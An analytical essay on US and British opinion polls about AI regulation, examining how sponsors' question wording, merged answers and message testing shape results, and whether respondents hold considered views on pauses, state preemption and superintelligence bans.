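In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that led a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban, commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed including the ban in the bill. In the same poll, 81% agreed with a statement ending "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which had a much more obvious right answer than the question about the bill.

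A few days later, TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, sponsored a Morning Consult poll of 2,065 registered voters. The headline result in TechNet's *New Poll* was that 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development. In the full results, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 69% agreed that a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big developers and make it harder for small companies to compete. "Patchwork" is a loaded word because it already suggests disorder. A repeat poll in November, reported in TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), found 75% in favour of a single national policy.

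The two sponsors' headlines are compatible, although they look contradictory, because a national standard and a ban on state laws are different proposals. Common Sense Media's chief executive objected that the ban put no federal protections in place. A voter could want one national law and still oppose blocking state laws before Congress had written it. In the Echelon poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

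Agreement with one-sided statements is less informative. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported that 53% of Echelon's respondents trusted state and local leaders more than Washington to regulate AI appropriately, while 15% trusted Washington more. Yet 69% of TechNet's respondents agreed that state and local governments lacked the technical knowledge or capacity to identify security vulnerabilities their AI laws could create. Some people probably believed both, but others may simply have agreed with the statement they were shown.

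A third sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), asked about the ban itself. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, IFS employees Toscano and Bailey (2025) reported that 55% of 763 voters surveyed by YouGov in June opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. IFS had also warned against overriding state laws, so its poll was not a neutral check either, but the result was close to Echelon's 59%.

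In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute put the options into a single question for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Half of the 1,007 likely voters polled wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law, 20% wanted states to keep setting their own rules, and 16% wanted to bar states from doing so. This fits both the opposition that Echelon found and TechNet's majority for a national policy, though the institute also has a stake in the issue.

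### A merged answer on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette ran in September and October 2025. One headline result in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

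That figure combines two answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe. The firm called both groups "not bought in". Both oppose building it now, so the total is a fair measure of that opposition. But a headline about "prohibition" could easily mislead readers about the 34%, who accept superhuman AI in principle. The institute's summary did name both answers, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the 30% separately.

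The wording presented the arguments on both sides fairly evenly but described the technology vividly. Respondents read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". They were also told that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations", and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Those who had never thought about the subject would have learned about the technology and how fast it might develop at the same time.

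The poll also asked about several policies one at a time. It found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until safety was proven. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. These questions did not show which of the two policies those respondents preferred.

The AI Policy Institute later asked people to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and an alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Support for a ban may therefore largely reflect a dislike of leaving AI unregulated. Campaigns for a ban and campaigns for ordinary regulation could each cite a majority from the same survey.

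Supporters of regulation also continued to use leading questions. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. 63% said yes. The wording supplied the dangers, so respondents had only to say whether they were possible. The next question in the published results was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release.

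### When a poll is looking for a message

Campaigners against rapid AI development have tested messages openly. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, the campaign's founder, Nik Samoylov, described surveys to find "narratives that can convince people" of the need for a moratorium. He planned to turn the results into a handbook. Because he stated this purpose, readers could tell that the surveys were not a neutral measurement of opinion.

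In 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacked the purpose of a survey by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* objected to a question that made people choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and helping those companies, even if they eliminated jobs. It also objected to a statement about an economy "already rigged for the elite", which 64% of respondents agreed with. Blue Rose had then tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far it moved voters towards Democrats.

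The objection to the forced choice is sound, because the question left out anyone who thinks AI can benefit both workers and companies. The advertisement test, however, can correctly show that a claim wins votes even if the claim is false, though it cannot show that voters already believed it. ITIF also complained that Blue Rose gave more prominence to the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful than to a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Selective emphasis does not make the 69% figure wrong, and ITIF accepted that the public's underlying anxieties were real.

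Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for IFS and reported in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026) that they had worded every question as neutrally as possible. They also reported that one respondent called them "clearly biased pro-AI", and they offered such comments as evidence that the survey was not biased against AI companies. The comments are weak evidence of this, because they came from people who chose to write something, and a person who detests AI may see even a question slanted against it as too kind. The survey's main question offered four descriptions of AI: "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" and "exciting". The first two together drew 71%, but there was no neutral option.

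The same survey included a better-designed message test, in which Toscano and Stone showed people statements by public figures without naming the speakers, so that the speakers' reputations would not affect the answers. Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation won 32%, with 31% disagreeing. These results apply only to the statements tested, and a milder case for AI might have done better. Sam Altman's statement about faster scientific progress got 38% agreement and only 18% disagreement.

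In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objected to message testing by AI's opponents. He respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but was concerned about organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cited a British study in which warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warnings about AI's use in warfare and its harm to the environment had worked better. He expected campaigners to switch to those arguments whether or not these were their real concerns.

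The AI Policy Institute argued in its fundraising appeal that without advocacy polling, "industry-funded narratives" would meet less opposition. The appeal did not address Ng, but its argument can serve as a reply to him. The Chamber's poll gives the argument some support, because AIPI's polls gave journalists a rival figure to set against the Chamber's. The argument justifies measuring opinion and publishing the questions, but it does not answer Ng's complaint about campaigners who choose which fears to voice by how well those fears test with the public.

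## Whether the answers were considered opinions

Even when a survey asks a fair question of a representative sample, people can give answers they made up on the spot. Survey researchers call such an answer a pseudo-opinion, or non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans who were asked the same policy questions two years apart changed sides in a way that looked random. He concluded that on some issues much of the public had no real view and answered effectively at random.

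A considered opinion is one that a person holds after learning the main facts and the arguments on both sides. Many opinions fall between that and an answer made up for the pollster. For example, someone who has distrusted intelligent machines for years may never have heard the case for them.

Salience is how readily people think of an issue unprompted, and how important they consider it relative to other issues. People can hold stable views on issues of low salience. Few people often think about food hygiene inspections, but most would probably give the same answer this year and next if a pollster asked about abolishing them. Low salience makes pseudo-opinions more likely, because people have had less reason to form a view, but it does not prove that pseudo-opinions are common.

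To apply Converse's test to AI, a pollster would have to question the same people repeatedly. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction by AI barely moved during 2023, but a total can stay steady while individuals change their answers. Suppose 26% of respondents are firmly concerned, 34% are firmly unconcerned, and 40% answer by tossing a coin. Every poll will show about 46% concerned, even though about half of the coin-tossers change their answer from one interview to the next.

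### Everyday worry and unprompted answers

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and about 7% a lot or more. Worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting it to cause extinction, perhaps because people can more easily picture losing a job than humanity ending.

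Rethink Priorities had no figures on how much people worried about other issues, so the 72% is hard to judge on its own. An Ipsos survey from around the same time found that 71% of Americans were concerned about AI's impact on jobs and society, compared with 85% for crime and 86% for hacking and data breaches. Only 28% were very concerned about AI, while around 40% were very concerned about several other issues.

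Pollsters can also measure salience by asking an open question and counting how many people mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 British adults and estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

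When YouGov gave British respondents a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, about 17% chose AI, a larger share than had named it in answer to an open question. The share for climate change was lower with the list, at 38%. People tended to pick about two items from YouGov's list but wrote down three of their own for the open question. That difference would lower every figure in the YouGov poll, so the increase for AI is striking. Rethink Priorities suggested that extinction by AI may not occur to people until a pollster mentions it, or that they think of it but fear looking silly. In the second case, the open question understates how many people have AI in mind.

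Axios and Morning Consult polled 2,203 adults in late October 2023 and found that 69% were concerned about the development of AI. Yet regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities, well behind preventing a government shutdown and reforming health care. Axios wrote in its headline that AI regulation "is not a priority for Americans", which fits the ranking. But 27% called it a top priority and another 33% called it an important but lower priority, so a majority considered it important.

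The advocates did not dispute AI's low ranking among political issues. When the AI Policy Institute announced its joint poll with Dean Ball in September 2024, it described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics" and attributed this to the technology's moderate effects so far. It still thought politicians had reason to act, because so many voters favoured slowing AI down.

Putting AI low on a list can be a considered judgement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% mentioned, was that other things mattered more, especially climate change. The statement encouraged that comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war, but these respondents could at least explain their answer.

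### The argument that the support is empty

In the April 2023 forum discussion of YouGov's first poll, one commenter warned against reading much into the results. The commenter argued that the public knew nothing about extinction by AI, so the answers did not reflect real beliefs. The commenter said they would change easily and would not lead anyone to act or affect how people voted or which leaders they trusted.

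Another participant drew a parallel with climate change, noting that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet European green parties had seen no great surge in votes. Someone replied that green parties often oppose nuclear power, so a person frightened of climate change might have good reason not to vote for them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) later raised the same doubt about action on AI, finding little strong evidence that the CAIS statement and other prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating it.

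One person replied to the sceptical commenter that most people lack "real beliefs" on most topics. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses polls on AI but trusts polls on, say, banking rules, but it does not make the AI polls a better guide to votes. The same person expected the public to become very concerned if AI became more salient, and thought the polls might meanwhile make policymakers more interested in regulation. Rethink Priorities added in a reply that good methods existed for polling on issues people rarely think about, but that YouGov had not used them very well.

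The evidence from 2023 suggests that people did not answer at random. More people supported a pause than opposed one under every wording that YouGov and Rethink Priorities tried. Rethink Priorities also found that support for a pause was higher among people who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it, or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Random answers would not produce those links, but a vague dislike of AI could, even in people who had never thought about a pause.

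The sceptics have a stronger case on detailed legislation such as California's SB 1047, where polls that gave rival descriptions of the bill got opposite results. Many respondents must have relied on the description they were given, since they were unlikely to know what was in the bill.

### The comparison with banning slaughterhouses

People debating the AI polls on the forum compared them with polls in which almost half of American adults backed a ban on factory farming. The Sentience Institute, which studies social change, and two independent researchers, Norwood and Murray, had already found that about 39% to 43% of Americans supported banning slaughterhouses.

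Those answers seemed inconsistent with people's behavior and their other answers. Only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, and in the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey 97% agreed that eating meat was a personal choice. Norwood and Murray asked supporters of the ban whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat, and that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% said they had not.

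In 2022 Rethink Priorities tried a fuller question on 700 Americans. Everyone read an explanation of what a slaughterhouse is, an argument that killing animals is wrong, and an argument that people have a right to eat meat. Half of the sample, the treatment group, also had to explain their answer. A survey of 2,698 people then used only the treatment version.

| Question | Support for a ban | 95% interval |
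|---|---|---|
| Earlier surveys | About 39–43% | |
| Definition and both arguments | 20.4% | 11.0–34.7% |
| The same, with a request for reasons | 7.9% | 4.3–14.0% |
| Larger survey, with a request for reasons | 15.7% | 13.0–18.8% |

The intervals in the experiment are very wide. A simple random sample of 350 people would have a margin of about 4 points around 20.4%, so the weighting probably gave a few respondents a great deal of influence. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 20.4% and 7.9% about 3% of the time. Asking for reasons therefore probably did lower support, but the size of the effect is unknown. Support was twice as high in the larger survey, which made the same request, perhaps because that survey also contained many other questions about animals. The drop from around 40% to 20% or less is better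 established, although the earlier surveys also used different samples and answer options.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities gave two reasons to expect a smaller gap between stated and real support for a pause on AI than for a ban on slaughterhouses. Most people eat meat, so a slaughterhouse ban would go against their own interests, while a pause would not. People may also feel more pressure to condemn factory farming than to condemn AI.

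The evidence fits the point about self-interest fairly well. Rethink Priorities recruited people from Prolific for its surveys on both subjects, and its questions mentioned both sides. Support for an AI pause was 51%, at most 18 points below YouGov's figures. Support for a slaughterhouse ban was 16% to 20% among respondents who were not split by condition or who gave no reasons, about 19 to 27 points below the earlier surveys. But people have little to lose from a pause only if they expect little from AI, and those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one.

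The pause questions also did not mention any personal sacrifice, and mentioning one can lower support. In a 2019 survey by Britton and Norwood, about 26% agreed with a slaughterhouse ban, but only 18% agreed when the statement added that they would stop eating meat. Rethink Priorities calculated these percentages from the data, and Norwood could not confirm them.

The point about social pressure has less evidence to support it. The researcher cited Rethink Priorities' check for hidden fears of extinction, but that check cannot show whether people felt they ought to support a pause. Respondents also answered both sets of questions privately online, where they had less reason to impress anyone.

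### Opinions after reading the arguments

Pollsters can find considered opinions more directly by informing people before asking them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. The questionnaire opened with a briefing on what AI can do, its benefits and the concerns about it. Respondents then judged arguments for and against most of the proposals before giving a final answer.

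| Proposal | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions about people, such as on loans or medical cover | 79% | 20% |
| Audit such systems already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI | 74% | 26% |
| Label deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio | 80% | 20% |
| Ban deepfakes in political campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |

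Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each of the five arguments against testing convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for the five arguments in favour. At least 53% must have found both the argument that companies cut corners on safety and the argument that officials would build their own biases into the tests convincing. Many people may have seen merit on both sides, or may tend to call any argument convincing.

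The final question had no neutral option, which makes the majorities look firmer than they were. On that question, 79% favoured testing, but only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least 9% of respondents therefore favoured testing while rating it no better than tolerable.

The researchers did not ask for people's views on the proposals before the briefing, so the survey cannot show how much the briefing changed them. A comparison with a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities suggests that support for regulation does not disappear once people hear the arguments against it. That poll asked about an agency like the Food and Drug Administration without giving such a briefing, and about 77% of those who took a side were in favour. In the Maryland survey, 80% favoured testing, which the questionnaire also compared with drug approval.

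Support was also higher among groups expected to know more. It was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those with a high school education or less. Independents had heard less about AI than Democrats or Republicans and were less supportive, at 63%. If support came mainly from ignorance, the less informed groups should have been more supportive. But these results concern particular rules for AI products and cannot show whether support for a pause would survive the same treatment.

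For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article tried to frighten readers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risks, and the third moved from fear to hope. Everyone then answered questions about pausing and regulating AI, modelled on those Rethink Priorities had used.

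The frightening article raised support for a pause the most. Support was higher among readers who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. All three articles raised support for regulation compared with the control group. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation the most on average, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work, but the differences between the three articles were too small to rule out chance. The frightening article increased the share of people who rated the risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%.

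The sceptics can point out that one short article was enough to change people's answers. That alone does not show that the original answers were unconsidered, because people also revise considered opinions when they learn something. A better test would include an article arguing that the risks are exaggerated and a second interview some weeks later. The student used only one article for each emotional tone, so differences in content or credibility could also explain some of the results.

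### How salient AI became in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 67% of adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it. In the same survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

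In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. 40% called it extremely urgent and 37% very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Older voters felt the most urgency, at 84% of those aged 65 and over compared with 69% of those under 30. YouGov's 2023 results on extinction showed the reverse age pattern, though the questions were different.

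Polling by Blue Rose Research made AI seem much less important to the public. In a ranking separate from the questions ITIF criticised, AI came 29th of 39 issues, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. AI had nevertheless risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, and it ranked above guns, climate change and abortion.

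The Fox News and Blue Rose results can both be right. Voters in the Fox News poll could call AI regulation urgent without choosing it over other issues, and many might have said the same about health care or prices. A ranking measures how important AI is to voters relative to other issues. AI placed 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's ranking, about as far down the list as its 11th of 15 in the 2023 Axios poll, but the lists contained different issues, so comparing them can't show whether AI has risen. Blue Rose's own comparison over time is better evidence that it has.

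The commenter who expected concern to grow as the issue became more prominent was therefore at least partly right. It is harder to tell whether that concern affects votes. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", a larger share than in any other area. Voters who see no difference between the candidates on AI cannot use the issue to choose between them, even if they feel strongly about it.
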